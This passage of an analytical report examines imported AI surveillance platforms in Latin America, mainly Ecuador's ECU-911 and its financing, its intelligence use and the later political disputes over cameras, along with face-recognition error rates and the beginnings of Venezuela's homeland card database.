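# Imported AI surveillance systems in Latin America and their effects on government

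## What are these surveillance platforms, and how did they reach Latin America?

Since about 2011, governments across Latin America have bought large public surveillance systems from foreign companies. The best documented are ECU-911 in Ecuador, which opened in 2012, VEN911 in Venezuela, which began with a 2013 contract, and BOL-110 in Bolivia, which opened in 2019. The state-owned China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC) supplied all three. Other governments in the region bought from Chinese, Israeli, Russian, US and European firms.

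Governments usually buy a safe-city platform, a package that links public cameras, emergency calls, police dispatch and data analysis in one system. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traces the label to *ping an chengshi*, a Chinese model of city management that the telecoms company Huawei sells at home and abroad. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, Greitens (2020) counted a place as having a platform only if software combined data from several sources, such as cameras, criminal records and other government databases, and sent it to a command centre. Operators there watch camera feeds, answer emergency calls and direct police. A city that had only bought Chinese cameras did not count. Even under this definition, Greitens found Chinese platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019.

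### From the camera to the archive

A street camera compresses its video and sends it over a cable or radio link to a data centre, where video management software records it. The software is also used to search and share the feeds, and it controls which users can see them. The public rarely hears of this software, but anyone who wants to know who can watch a given street has to start with its list of users.

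A copy of the feed may then go to AI analytics software, which can match faces, read number plates, spot objects and count crowds. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists noise detection, abandoned-object detection and social media monitoring among the functions Huawei offers under that label. Some of these functions are now routine. The public security secretariat of the Brazilian state of Bahia planned to use 4,941 cameras during the 2026 Carnival, partly to count crowds, according to SSP-BA (2026).

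Licence-plate recognition is the easiest of these tools to understand. The software finds the plate in the frame, reads the characters, and logs where and when the vehicle passed. Police can check each reading against a list of stolen cars. They can also keep the readings, and a few months of records will show where a driver lives and works.

The results reach an operator, who may see an alert with two photographs side by side or a wall of live video. The operator decides whether to send a patrol. The footage also goes into an archive, where police can search it until the system deletes or overwrites it.

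Many early systems had little or no analytics and relied on people watching screens. *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina* (Venturini and Garay, 2021), a survey by Latin American digital-rights groups, found 38 government face-recognition systems in nine countries, only seven of which predated 2018. *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (AFP, 2026) describes dozens of officers in São Paulo's monitoring centre facing images from 40,000 cameras. With so many cameras per officer, nobody sees most of the video unless software flags it or someone looks for it later.

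One manufacturer seldom makes all these parts, so buyers hire an integrator, a company that combines equipment from many makers into one system and often maintains it. CEIEC was the integrator for ECU-911. It wrote the software that connects the system and combined mostly Chinese equipment with storage from the US firm Hewlett Packard, according to officials interviewed for *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad* (Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, 2023).

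Rio de Janeiro's military police, the force that patrols the state's streets, assembled its system piece by piece. Four of its officers describe the purchases in *Reconhecimento Facial* (Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 the force bought 2,000 licences for video management software, but only 100 permanent licences for face matching, from the Russian company NTechLab. It also bought or rented some cameras with licences included, and can now run face recognition on 173 cameras in total. The number of cameras a police force has is therefore a poor guide to how much face recognition it does.

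### How the software matches a face

Face recognition needs a way to capture images, software to analyse them and a database of faces for comparison. The software finds a face in the image and turns it into a template, a string of numbers that describes it. It compares this template with the stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold the operator has set, the system raises an alert.

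The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms, and its *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) illustrates how the score required for a match affects the results. A woman called Marcia walks through a video clip. The software loses track of her twice, so it treats her as three people and runs three searches. In one search, Marcia's own record comes first with a score of 4.498, and the runner-up gets 1.616. In the other two, a different woman, Mary, comes first with 3.142 and 2.901. With the threshold at 4.0, the system identifies Marcia and does not flag Mary. At 3.0, it would still identify Marcia but would also wrongly flag Mary to police. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to weigh missing wanted people against flagging the wrong ones.

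The scores have no common scale. Rio's police use a threshold of 77%, São Paulo's city guard recently went from 90% to 92%, and the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of London's deployments, gives 0.64. São Paulo's higher figure doesn't mean that it is stricter than London, and 77% is not the probability that two photographs show the same person.

Police use face recognition in two ways. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a list of wanted people as they pass a camera. It needs a threshold for how similar two faces must be before the software alerts the operator. Retrospective face recognition searches stored images for a person after the event. Its threshold can be zero, a setting that NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) uses to represent investigations, in which the software returns a ranked list and a person judges it. A government can own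 one without the other, though official language often doesn't distinguish between them. For example, the Bahia police order in SSP-BA (2024) puts database alerts and face searches under a single definition.

People are hard to identify in street video because they turn their heads, the cameras hang high, and compression and movement blur the detail. The software has still improved a great deal. In NIST's test footage of a public space, the best algorithm of 2015 missed 26% of the people it should have found, and the best of 2024 missed 1%. For a busy concourse, the figures were 35% and 5%. These are the best results from any company that entered, so a city that bought an average product in 2016 and never updated it has a much weaker system. Rankings also need careful reading. Ferreira and colleagues note that NTechLab came first in a NIST test on police mugshots in 2021 but was nineteenth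 in 2025. Mugshots show still, front-facing subjects in good light, unlike most street video, and NTechLab was not among the 11 developers that entered the 2024 video test.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Here is an invented example. In one day 100,000 faces pass a city's cameras, and 20 of them belong to wanted people. The software recognises 90% of the wanted people, so it raises 18 true alerts and misses two. It also raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else. That sounds negligible, but 0.1% of 99,980 is about 100. The share of alerts that are right is

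18 ÷ (18 + 100) ≈ 15%,

or roughly one in seven. Wanted people are so rare in a crowd that a tiny error rate among all the others outweighs them. If the false-alert rate falls to 0.01%, about 18 alerts in 28 are right. If the rate stays at 0.1% and only two wanted people walk past, fewer than one alert in fifty is.

Figures from a 2019 street festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, were close to the invented numbers. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reported that cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and the software raised 903 alerts, about 0.07% of faces. Police served 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. More than 96% of the alerts led to neither a served warrant nor an arrest, although some of these may have been correct matches for people the police failed to reach.

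The rate is not always 0.1%. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Metropolitan Police's own false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about ten false alerts. At Oxford Circus on 12 February 2026, the force scanned an estimated 41,000 faces against a list of 17,282 people and got nine alerts, all of them correct. The British Transport Police had practically the same error rate but no correct alerts. Its cameras at London stations scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement from a campaign group opposed to the technology. The results depend as much on who walks past as on the software. These figures don't measure how many wanted people walked past unrecognised, because police logs record only alerts.

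Rio's police have published what happened after the alert. In the centre of the city in 2024 the software raised 1,312 alerts that matched someone on the wanted list:

| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Patrol did not find the person | 753 |
| Arrest on a warrant | 248 |
| Person stopped, no warrant in force | 139 |
| Person stopped, wrong person | 106 |
| System error or missing image | 58 |
| Person released under election law | 8 |

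Ferreira and colleagues put false positives at 8.1% of all alerts. Counting this way favors the software, because the total includes 753 people whom patrols never found, and nobody knows whether those matches were correct. Of the 501 people officers stopped, 106, or about one in five, were the wrong person.

### What an identity database adds

Surveillance systems identify people by matching camera images to records in a database. São Paulo's programme, Smart Sampa, keeps images of wanted and missing people, each tied to an identification number. According to the Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*, which covers May to November 2025, a match above 92% opens the person's entry in the national warrant database, which shows the offence, the warrant's expiry date, and the person's sex and place of birth. In Rio, the wanted list comes from a police portal that gives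 access to several state databases.

When a government matches camera images only against a wanted list, it can identify only the people on that list. If it connects the cameras to a civil registry with a photograph of every adult, it can identify almost anybody. Links to vehicle, benefit or health records would also let officials look up that person's history. People on the street would not notice the change, since the cameras would look the same.

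Some errors come from outdated warrant records rather than from the face recognition software. In São Paulo the city guard stopped 1,334 people after face alerts in those six months, and 1,198 of them went to jail. Officers took another 36 to a police station because the software had mistaken them for someone else. They took 88 more because nobody had updated the database after the warrants lapsed, an error that a better algorithm would not have prevented. Half of those 88 warrants were for unpaid child support. The city counts only people who were stopped, after staff had checked each alert by eye, so its figures reflect both the software and the human check and cannot be compared directly with Rio's.

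### Why governments bought them

Latin American cities were using surveillance cameras before the big Chinese contracts. Mexico City and Buenos Aires were among the first large cities in the region to adopt them, starting in the 2000s, with about 8,100 and 3,200 cameras respectively. According to Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, governments in the United States and Britain justified cameras by citing terrorist attacks, while Latin American mayors offered them as a response to voters' demands for action against robbery and violence. As a result, the cameras met less opposition in Latin America.

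Greitens's data fit this account in part. Countries with high crime rates are more likely to adopt Chinese platforms, but so are countries of strategic importance to China. A country's level of democracy has little to do with adoption, and the evidence that the platforms appeal especially to autocrats is weak. Of the Huawei agreements CSIS counted, 71% were in countries that the US group Freedom House rates "partly free" or "not free". That seems to contradict Greitens's finding, but the share means little unless one knows how many potential buyers fall into those categories. CSIS also notes that income predicts adoption about as well as freedom does.

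Elections create much of the demand for these platforms. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study of the mayors elected in Brazil's 26 state capitals in 2020. Fifteen had promised digital security technology in their programmes, and none of the programmes mentioned possible errors or human rights. São Paulo has since put up a public counter, the "prisômetro", showing arrests made through Smart Sampa. A critic quoted by Brasil de Fato called it political marketing, while the city government called it transparency.

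Financing also helps explain how these platforms spread. The China Development Bank financed ECU-911 with a loan estimated at $240 million, on condition that CEIEC did the work. China Eximbank agreed to a similar arrangement in the Philippines, lending 19.11 billion of the 20.31 billion pesos for a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese partner. Such loans spare the buyer most of the initial cost and determine the supplier. They also suit ministries with few engineers, because one contract can cover equipment, installation, software and training. CSIS cites low prices as another attraction. Brazil allows domestic funding as well, through a 2019 ordinance that lets the national public security fund pay for video systems with face recognition and plate reading from any manufacturer.

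### Five levels of evidence

Five separate claims, each needing its own proof, connect a signed contract to the conclusion that a surveillance state exists. Public debate about these systems often skips the steps in between.

| Level | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted | A government signed for the system | Contract, loan agreement, tender award |
| Installed | The equipment is in place | Inventory, site visit, audit |
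| Working | It runs and does what the buyer paid for | Tests, fault reports, maintenance records |
| Used | Officials rely on it in their work | Search logs, alert and arrest records, court files |
| Used for political ends | Officials turned it on people because of their politics | Orders, testimony or case files that tie a use to a target |

Projects can fail at any stage. Of the 38 systems in Venturini and Garay's survey, 22 were active, eight were still being set up and three were pilots. The other five had been switched off or abandoned, including two that never went into operation. CSIS's count of 73 agreements includes memorandums of understanding, which may not lead to even the first stage of a project.

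The fifth level, political use, is the hardest to establish because officials who spy on opponents have good reason to leave no record. A lack of proof is therefore only weak evidence of innocence, but it is not evidence of guilt. Political use also does not require AI. It includes an operator turning an ordinary camera, of a kind available in the 1990s, towards a protest on a superior's order.

Much of what journalists and researchers know about these platforms comes from the sellers, whose brochures describe a product but don't prove any of the last three levels. The buyer may have licensed only half the functions, the cameras may have broken in the second year, and only the buyer's own records can show who searched for whom. Sellers also gain by exaggerating. Huawei stated in 2018 that its safe-city products served over 700 cities in more than 100 countries. That is well above any independent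 count, and Greitens suspects the true number is somewhere in between. One Huawei presentation credited an unnamed "XX Safe City" with a rise in citizen satisfaction from 60.2% to 98.3%. In Kenya, the company claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the areas its systems covered. CSIS checked the police figures for the two cities involved and found a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.

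Critics of the technology rely on the same brochures. A page advertising social media monitoring shows that Huawei offered it, but not whether any police force in Latin America ever used it.

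## What did Ecuador build with ECU-911, and who used it?

Before ECU-911, Ecuadorians had several emergency numbers, and the government admitted in its 2011–2013 national security plan that the services behind them responded only partially and unreliably. The plan proposed one network of centres that would take every emergency call, watch public places by camera and send whichever service was needed. Rafael Correa, president from 2007 to 2017, wanted the network to serve "integral security", which covered disasters and health as well as crime. The plan therefore put the police in the same network as the fire brigades, the Red Cross, the health ministry, the transit agency, local governments and the defence ministry.

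Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, whose 2023 study gives the fullest account of ECU-911's origins, trace the idea to 2008, when the government set up a technical commission of officials from the security ministry and the navy. The commission studied city security projects in Argentina, Brazil, China, England, Spain and the United States. Ecuador had little of its own to build on. Quito had 136 cameras in 2008, and Guayaquil had 205 in 2005.

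Ecuadorian officials also went to see the system Beijing used during the 2008 Olympics. They were interested, and China offered to finance a similar project, adapted to Ecuador's requirements, on condition that CEIEC built it. A second commission travelled to Beijing in January 2011 to settle the terms. Soon afterwards the coordinating minister of security, Vice-Admiral Homero Arellano, signed an agreement with CEIEC.

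A Chinese partner also suited Correa's foreign policy. He wanted Ecuador to depend less on the United States, which closed its military base at Manta in 2009 after Ecuador's new constitution banned foreign bases. China was meanwhile becoming Ecuador's main lender.

### A loan secured on oil

The $240 million from the China Development Bank was probably part of a credit of about $2.05 billion that the bank gave Ecuador in 2011. AidData, a US research group with a database of Chinese lending, thinks the money came from the $1.4 billion of that credit that was discretionary (*CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*). If so, Ecuador paid a fixed interest rate of 7.159% over eight years, with a two-year grace period and a last instalment due in December 2019.

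Oil secured the whole credit, of which ECU-911 accounted for about 12%. The state company PetroEcuador had to sell PetroChina at least 72,000 barrels of crude or fuel oil a day while the loan agreement ran. PetroChina paid for the oil into PetroEcuador's account at the China Development Bank, in China. PetroEcuador had to keep at least 130% of each quarter's repayment there, so the lender would already be holding the cash if Ecuador fell behind.

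AidData's reconstruction is hard to reconcile with the account that officials gave Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane. If Ecuador could spend the $1.4 billion as it liked, the requirement to hire CEIEC must have come from another part of the deal between the two governments. The loan and supply contracts would settle this.

Huawei's direct sales to ECU-911 were small, though the company often appears in headlines about the system. Finance ministry reports show about $700,000 of Huawei equipment in 2014 and another $900,000 in 2015 and 2016 for a mobile broadband system for emergency crews. Many of the cameras were also Huawei's. China donated $15.4 million worth of goods in 2015 and $10 million for a laboratory at the Quito headquarters in 2016. President Xi Jinping visited the Quito centre that November, seven months after an earthquake on the coast, and staff told him how the system had helped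 the victims.

### Sixteen centres and 62 million calls

Correa opened the first centre on 6 February 2012 in Samborondón, next to Guayaquil. The Quito command centre opened in December. By 2016 ECU-911 had two national centres, five zonal ones and nine local ones, with about 4,600 cameras in total, and it later had about 6,400.

Emergency calls made up most of the work. Between 2012 and 2016 the centres received about 62 million calls, of which about 10 million, or one in six, needed a response from one of the services. That is over 5,000 emergencies a day, which helps explain why later presidents who detested Correa kept his system running. ECU-911 does well on the first four of the five levels of evidence. Ecuador contracted for it and installed it, and it worked well enough for people to rely on it every day.

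Ecuadorians have always run the centres. A small group of technicians trained in China and taught their colleagues at home. Former officials told Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane that this training covered only how to operate the equipment. The designers copied the US 911 service for the emergency number and British practice for the cameras. The British government sent specialists from its College of Policing to teach video surveillance to the operators. One former director said the planners had surrounded the centres with public parks so that they wouldn't look like closed security compounds.

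The service also wrote its own rules, including a chain of custody for its video and confidentiality for emergency calls. Ecuador had no data protection law at the time, so these rules were the main protection for anyone on camera. A chain of custody protects recordings meant for court, but it does little to restrain an official who watches a live feed without saving it.

Besides cameras, the state could use phones to find people. Mobile operators had to provide phone locations to within 50 metres for emergencies, according to *Ecuador*, a report on internet freedom by the US group Freedom House. The report also mentions accounts of face recognition in places such as airports and of a new system for tracking phones. This is weak evidence for calling ECU-911 an AI system, and for most of its history it has relied on people watching screens.

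### What reporters saw at the intelligence agency

On 24 April 2019 the New York Times published *Made in China, Exported to the World*, an investigation of ECU-911 by Paul Mozur, Jonah Kessel and Melissa Chan. Its main finding was that the National Intelligence Secretariat (SENAIN) also received video from the police cameras.

The Verge's *Ecuador's intelligence agency caught monitoring public video feeds* describes how reporters discovered the monitoring by accident while at an unmarked SENAIN bunker for an interview. One of them turned what he took for a dimmer switch, and a frosted window cleared to show agents watching feeds from cameras that the government had installed to help police fight crime. Freedom House, citing a video from the reporters' newspaper, adds that SENAIN's offices reportedly had a direct mirror of the ECU-911 cameras, meaning a second screen room that received the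 same live pictures.

This mattered because SENAIN, which Correa's government created in 2009, had spied illegally on politicians, journalists and activists, as leaked documents later showed. In 2015 hackers published emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, that showed it had contracts with the Ecuadorian government. A developer at the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, analysed the leak and concluded that the government had targeted judges, members of the electoral council and political parties. SENAIN had already persecuted people without needing cameras.

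Some people who had been watched spoke to the press. Ecuador Times repeats the testimony of one of them, Pazmiño, a critic of police corruption whom secret agents had kept under personal surveillance. He described "a direct collaboration" between ECU-911, SENAIN and the people who monitor or persecute political and social figures. The same article reports that there were about 3,000 operators and that SENAIN staff had access to all 16 centres.

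Pazmiño could know that agents followed him, but he was much less able to know what they had on their screens. The investigation therefore rests on three facts: the agency could watch the cameras, it had a record of abuse, and at least one critic said the two were connected. It is reasonable to infer that agents used ECU-911 to follow opponents, but accounts of the investigation mention no search log, order or case file that would prove it.

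TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019), a short summary from a news site that covers Chinese technology, notes that the reporters also questioned whether the system worked against crime, because it had too few cameras and too few people to watch them. A shortage of staff is less of an obstacle to political surveillance, because watching one front door takes one person rather than the thousands needed to watch a whole city.

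The reporters visited under Lenín Moreno, who succeeded Correa in 2017 and soon became his bitter enemy, so the agents behind the glass were working for Moreno's government. Moreno responded by blaming Correa. Flores (2022) recounts in *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* that Moreno stressed that such practices were no longer part of his government, and that his interior minister, María Paula Romo, said that "people's access to information is only used for security purposes."

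Moreno had by then abolished SENAIN. In September 2018 he replaced it by decree with a Strategic Intelligence Centre, known as CIES, which according to Freedom House inherited all of SENAIN's functions, powers, obligations and budget. The decree included a promise to respect the constitution. Freedom House places the camera mirror at the offices of "SENAIN (now CIES)" and gives no indication that anyone disconnected it.

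### The academic reply

Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane tested the claim that China had exported an authoritarian model of surveillance to Ecuador. They read government documents, press coverage and the small academic literature, and in 2022 they interviewed people who had made decisions about the system. Their article quotes five of them: two former ECU-911 directors, one of whom had also been interior minister, an undersecretary then serving at ECU-911, a former deputy defence minister and an intelligence official.

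They conclude that the claim is unfounded, and their case is strong on the system's design. Ecuadorian officials looked at six countries before choosing a supplier, and they defined the requirements themselves. They took British advice on cameras and put the whole system under a security doctrine that Correa's government had developed. Although China supplied the money, the contractor and most of the equipment, a good deal of evidence contradicts the description of ECU-911 as a Chinese system that Beijing planted in a passive country.

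The origin of a design does not determine how officials use it. An operator taught by a British police trainer to follow a pickpocket through a crowd can use the same skills to follow a trade unionist. The authors also point out that ECU-911 has published resolutions and reports on its website since 2014, which they see as evidence against the charge of secrecy. But such administrative documents would not normally reveal who watched which camera.

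The study relies mainly on the intelligence official for evidence about political use. She denied that the state had used ECU-911 to watch citizens. She confirmed that the intelligence service had access to the video, but said staff seldom used it because it produced no strategic information. They used IBM Watson, an American AI product, for their daily analysis.

Her confirmation of access is the most valuable statement in the study because it comes from inside the institution, runs against its interest, and matches what the reporters saw through the window. Her claim that the video was rarely useful is much weaker, because she was defending her own service and the study offers no usage records to support her. Her reason concerned strategic intelligence, which covers things like threats to the state and trends in organised crime, and street video probably does add little to that. But the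 accusation was that SENAIN agents followed individual critics, and a camera outside somebody's home is very useful for following them.

The study criticizes the newspaper for speaking to nobody from Correa's side, ignoring the local demand for security that had led to the system, and overlooking the fact that Ecuadorians ran it. The first omission is the most serious because Moreno's government was fighting Correa in public and had a strong motive to help reporters who were writing about his abuses. The study also raises concerns about the article's influence. By December 2022, Google Scholar listed 87 citations, and US politicians had used the article to argue against Ecuador's cooperation with China.

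But the study has the opposite gap. It quotes five officials, three of whom had helped run ECU-911, and nobody who said the state had watched them. Former directors can explain why they bought a system and how they meant it to work, but they are poor witnesses on whether the intelligence agency in another building misused the feed.

In an interview, the serving undersecretary praised ECU-911 for its leading role in events including the 2016 earthquake, the demonstrations of October 2019 and the pandemic. During a mass protest, an emergency service sends ambulances and keeps roads open, and it may also track marchers for the police. His remark deserved a follow-up question, but the article does not explore which of these activities he had in mind.

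Together, the two accounts establish that Ecuador's intelligence service could watch ECU-911's cameras under at least one president and very probably under two. Neither shows how often it did so, or against whom. The strongest version of the newspaper's story, that the cameras became a tool of persecution, is plausible but unproven. The academic reply includes an interview with the intelligence official that contradicts the strongest version of its own argument, that American diplomacy invented the danger.

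### Decline without disconnection

ECU-911's equipment deteriorated after 2017 as Moreno cut public spending. Officials let CEIEC's support contract lapse at the start of 2019 because they thought the price unreasonable. In May 2021 an opposition legislator, Pamela Aguirre, said that 17% of the cameras, around 1,000, were past their useful life. This figure comes from one politician, but ECU-911 officials were by then planning to replace hardware and software.

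Moreno and his successor, Guillermo Lasso, moved Ecuador back towards the United States, but neither tried to switch the system off. Critics focused on secrecy. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, studied Ecuador for a 2021 report. According to Global Voices, it complained that the state was opaque about how it bought and used face recognition, and that no adequate legal framework governed surveillance. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) describes ECU-911 as a project that began with emergency response and ended in technological, financial and operational dependence on China. If the loan ended on schedule in 2019, the claim of financial dependence is out of date. The description also gives little weight to the role of the Ecuadorian officials who designed the system and kept it.

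### The 2025 intelligence law

The law on intelligence access changed under Daniel Noboa, president since November 2023. The older public security law already obliged state bodies to give SENAIN any information it required, as long as the president knew of the request. In June 2025 the National Assembly passed a new intelligence law with 77 votes. *Asamblea Nacional aprueba Ley de Inteligencia con 77 votos* (Morales, 2025) reported an immediate dispute over whether the law would let agents obtain data without a court order. The committee text, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica de Inteligencia* (Asamblea Nacional, 2025), presented the bill as a step towards legality, efficiency and transparency in intelligence work.

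The law created a national intelligence system that brings together police, prison, financial and customs intelligence. It came into force on 11 June, and the government issued detailed regulations on 15 July. Human rights and women's organisations then challenged the law and the regulations before the Constitutional Court. Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital-rights group, supported them with a brief that raised objections under five headings. The first concerns the transfer of information from public bodies, companies and private individuals to the intelligence system. This would cover street cameras, although none of the headings mentions them. The others concern the interception of communications, internet surveillance, data protection and public access to information.

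On 4 August 2025, a panel of the Corte Constitucional admitted the case and provisionally suspended twelve articles of the law, according to a later court order. The other articles stayed in force. A separate challenge before the same court disputes how the law was passed. The government had sent the law to the Assembly as an urgent economic bill, which shortens debate to 30 days, although its declared purpose was to protect state security. The court appears not to have ruled on the merits by mid-2026.

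The law probably changes little in practice for ECU-911's own cameras. ECU-911 is a state body, its video had reached the intelligence service years earlier, and an older law already obliged it to cooperate. The court's final ruling will matter most for cameras owned by shops, housing estates and companies, because a duty on private owners to hand over information would make far more video available.

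### Other people's cameras

On 10 June 2026, ECU-911's director, Juan Carlos Paladines, told an Assembly committee that the service needed access to the cameras of public and private institutions. He limited the request to specific cases and to what the law allows, according to Asamblea Nacional's *ECU 911 plantea integrar cámaras públicas y privadas para fortalecer la seguridad*. The committee was working on a bill to regulate video surveillance. How well these limits work will depend on whether the bill says who approves a request, and whether anyone outside ECU-911 can check the list of requests afterwards.

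Merizalde (2026) reported in *Alrededor de 21 mil cámaras de municipios están interconectadas al ECU 911* that 50 local governments had connected about 21,000 cameras to ECU-911 by August 2026. That is more than three times the number of ECU-911's own cameras. ECU-911's own total has barely changed since the study's figure of 6,400, so nearly all of the recent growth has come from connecting cameras that others bought. Ecuador has over 200 municipalities, and Merizalde found gaps in what is known about those that run cameras on their own.

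The headline figure of 21,000 connected cameras doesn't show whether ECU-911 can steer the cameras or only view their feeds, or whether the recordings are stored in a city data centre or a national one. These details determine who can search last month's video.

ECU-911 has also been taking cameras down. *Guayaquil desmonta 40 cámaras clandestinas en el norte de la ciudad* (Sotomayor, 2026) reports that a team removed 40 clandestine cameras in two districts of northern Guayaquil on 24 August 2026, bringing the city's total to at least 200. *Ecuador suma 1.150 cámaras retiradas* (Sotomayor, 2026) reports that the national total had reached 1,150 and that some of the cameras removed that day were mounted high up to cover streets and junctions. Ecuador allows people to install cameras inside their own property, with restrictions. There is good reason to remove hidden cameras that watch public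 streets, since criminal groups may own them. But the campaign also means that the agency with the country's largest camera network polices the cameras other people install.

### The fight over Quito's cameras

On 10 August 2026, Ecuador's interior ministry announced that it was taking operational command of Quito's municipal camera centre. It cited contracts that had been stalled since January and weaknesses in the data centres, according to Teleamazonas' *Ministerio del Interior asume control del centro de cámaras de seguridad* (2026). The ministry planned to integrate the cameras into police operations so that officers could identify and follow suspects while a crime was still in progress.

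The interior minister, John Reimberg, gave as a further reason that the network connections and the data centre were outside the official monitoring rooms, which he said had allowed "mirror rooms" to spread without proper security. The city government was among the institutions that used these mirror rooms to watch the feeds. El Heraldo's *Asume control del centro de cámaras de seguridad de Quito* (2026) also reports his denial that the takeover had anything to do with political rivalry. President Noboa went further and said the cameras could not be at the service of "spy networks", a remark that Mantilla (2026) used for the headline of *Daniel Noboa sobre las cámaras de Quito*.

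The mayor, Pabel Muñoz, denied that anyone had misused the cameras and pointed out that they already operated within ECU-911, according to Teleamazonas' *Pabel Muñoz* (2026). The city also disputed the scope of its agreement with the ministry. The next day, Mantilla's *¿Qué pasará con las cámaras de vigilancia de Quito?* (2026) reported that EmSeguridad, the municipal company that ran the system, had defended its management.

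If Muñoz was right about the connection to ECU-911, the national government could already view the video from Quito's cameras before it took them over. The takeover added the power to direct the cameras, run the data centre and decide who else could watch. Reimberg's technical complaint may still be justified, because a feed that reaches several rooms with weak security is a risk, and the city should want to know who is in those rooms. But a list of users and an independent audit would have dealt with that problem without a change of control. Reimberg's explanation in El Heraldo includes no case of anyone misusing the video.

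Muñoz won office in 2023 as the candidate of Correa's movement, and the takeover came sixteen weeks before local elections. Seven years earlier, reporters had found the ECU-911 feeds mirrored at an intelligence agency that Correa had created, and his opponents had treated this as proof of spying. Now a government hostile to Correa's movement was making much the same accusation against a city hall that the movement ran. In both cases the public learned that a second room existed, but not what people did there.

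A similar dispute had arisen in Guayaquil in June, when the Assembly opened an inquiry into alleged spying through the cameras of Segura EP, the municipal security company. Reimberg and senior police commanders appeared before the security committee, according to Teleamazonas' *Caso Segura EP* (2026). Such an inquiry could establish facts that journalists and academics could not, because legislators can ask for access logs and question operators.

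On election day, 29 November 2026, ECU-911 had more than 6,000 cameras running from 16 zonal centres and 14 smaller operating rooms. Clavijo (2026) reported in *Más de 6 000 cámaras del ECU 911 vigilan la jornada electoral* that 1,285 of them were assigned solely to the surroundings of polling places. Teleamazonas' *Elecciones en Ecuador* (2026) reported that the armed forces also deployed. Ecuador's level of violence is an obvious reason to watch the streets around polling stations. The cameras could record who came, when and with whom, though not how anyone voted. Both reports came out that morning, while people were still voting, so they document where the cameras pointed but not how anyone later used the video.

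## What does Venezuela's homeland card record, and how has it been used?

Venezuela's *carnet de la patria*, or homeland card, is an identity card with a QR code. It gives access to the Patria system, the database and apps through which the government pays welfare benefits. The ruling party scanned the card to record who came to vote, information that cameras outside Ecuador's polling places could also collect. The Patria system needs neither cameras nor AI, and it holds far more about each person than a street camera could capture.

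### From Shenzhen to the homeland card

Most of what the public knows about the card's origins comes from a Reuters investigation by Angus Berwick, which the Taipei Times reprinted. Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database* dates the investigation to 14 November 2018. Reuters reviewed confidential contracts and interviewed dozens of current and former employees of the government, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and Cantv, Venezuela's state telecoms company.

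In April 2008 President Hugo Chávez sent officials to Shenzhen to study China's national identity card. Anthony Daquin, the justice ministry's top information security adviser, was one of them. The aim was to provide papers to millions of Venezuelans who needed them to vote or open a bank account, and to replace existing cards, which a 2007 ministry report had found fragile and easy to forge. At ZTE's headquarters the officials learned that a card could also feed databases on its holder's finances, medical history and voting. Daquin told Reuters that his superiors "were looking to have citizen control".

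Daquin says he raised concerns about privacy in 2009. He says that in November of that year, six armed men in intelligence service uniforms seized him at a bakery in Caracas, beat him with pistols and made him pay $100,000. He booked a flight to the United States the same evening. Documents confirm his job, and people familiar with his work confirm that he was involved in the card project. The account of the assault rests on his word and his brother's. His claim about his superiors' motive is his own interpretation, though the database they later built is consistent with it.

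Venezuela first agreed to pay a Cuban state company $172 million for six million cards with radio chips, but the project failed. In 2016 it hired Soltein, a company based in Mexico whose directors were mostly former Cuban state employees, to design a platform for tracking subsidised food. That platform became the first version of the homeland card's database. The government then returned to ZTE because it wanted to know more about the people receiving the food. Officials had by then rejected radio chips, which could track a holder's location, as too expensive, so ZTE developed QR codes for less than $3 per account.

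Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, presented the card on television in December 2016, and from 2017 the government pressed people to register. In May 2017 anti-government activists broke into the database, copied records and deleted the accounts of officials, including Maduro's. Soon after, Maduro signed a $70 million contract with Cantv and a state bank for "national security" projects, including a central database for the card and a payment app. A related contract assigned the database and the app to ZTE but did not state its share of the $70 million. Su Qingfeng, the head of ZTE in Venezuela, confirmed that the company had sold servers for the database and was developing the app, but said it had no role in how Venezuela collected or used the data.

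The Reuters investigation caused outrage in Venezuela. Global Voices' *Venezuelans shudder at news of biometric ID deal with Chinese tech giant* (2018) describes fears of a Chinese-style social credit score that would decide who could use basic services. Reuters described detailed personal records and lists of people who had not voted, but no such score.

### What the system records

Registration begins with questions. Cardholders and rights groups told Reuters that staff asked about income, political activities and social media profiles before issuing a card. According to employees and screenshots of user records, the database stored:

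- date of birth, family, employment and income;
- property, medical history and state benefits received;
- social media presence, party membership and whether the person had voted.

The activists' screenshots also included home addresses, attendance at events of the ruling United Socialist Party (PSUV) and whether someone owned a pet. According to government figures, as many as 18 million people, more than half the population, had registered by 2018.

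Those details come from 2017 and 2018. A newer account is *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026), a joint report by the Venezuelan digital-rights group Conexión Segura y Libre and DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research unit. The project assessed the permissions the Patria app requests on a phone and how the app stores data, and drew on procurement records, leaked documents and interviews. Its most important findings concern the information users must enter to get paid, because a phone's permission settings cannot protect it.

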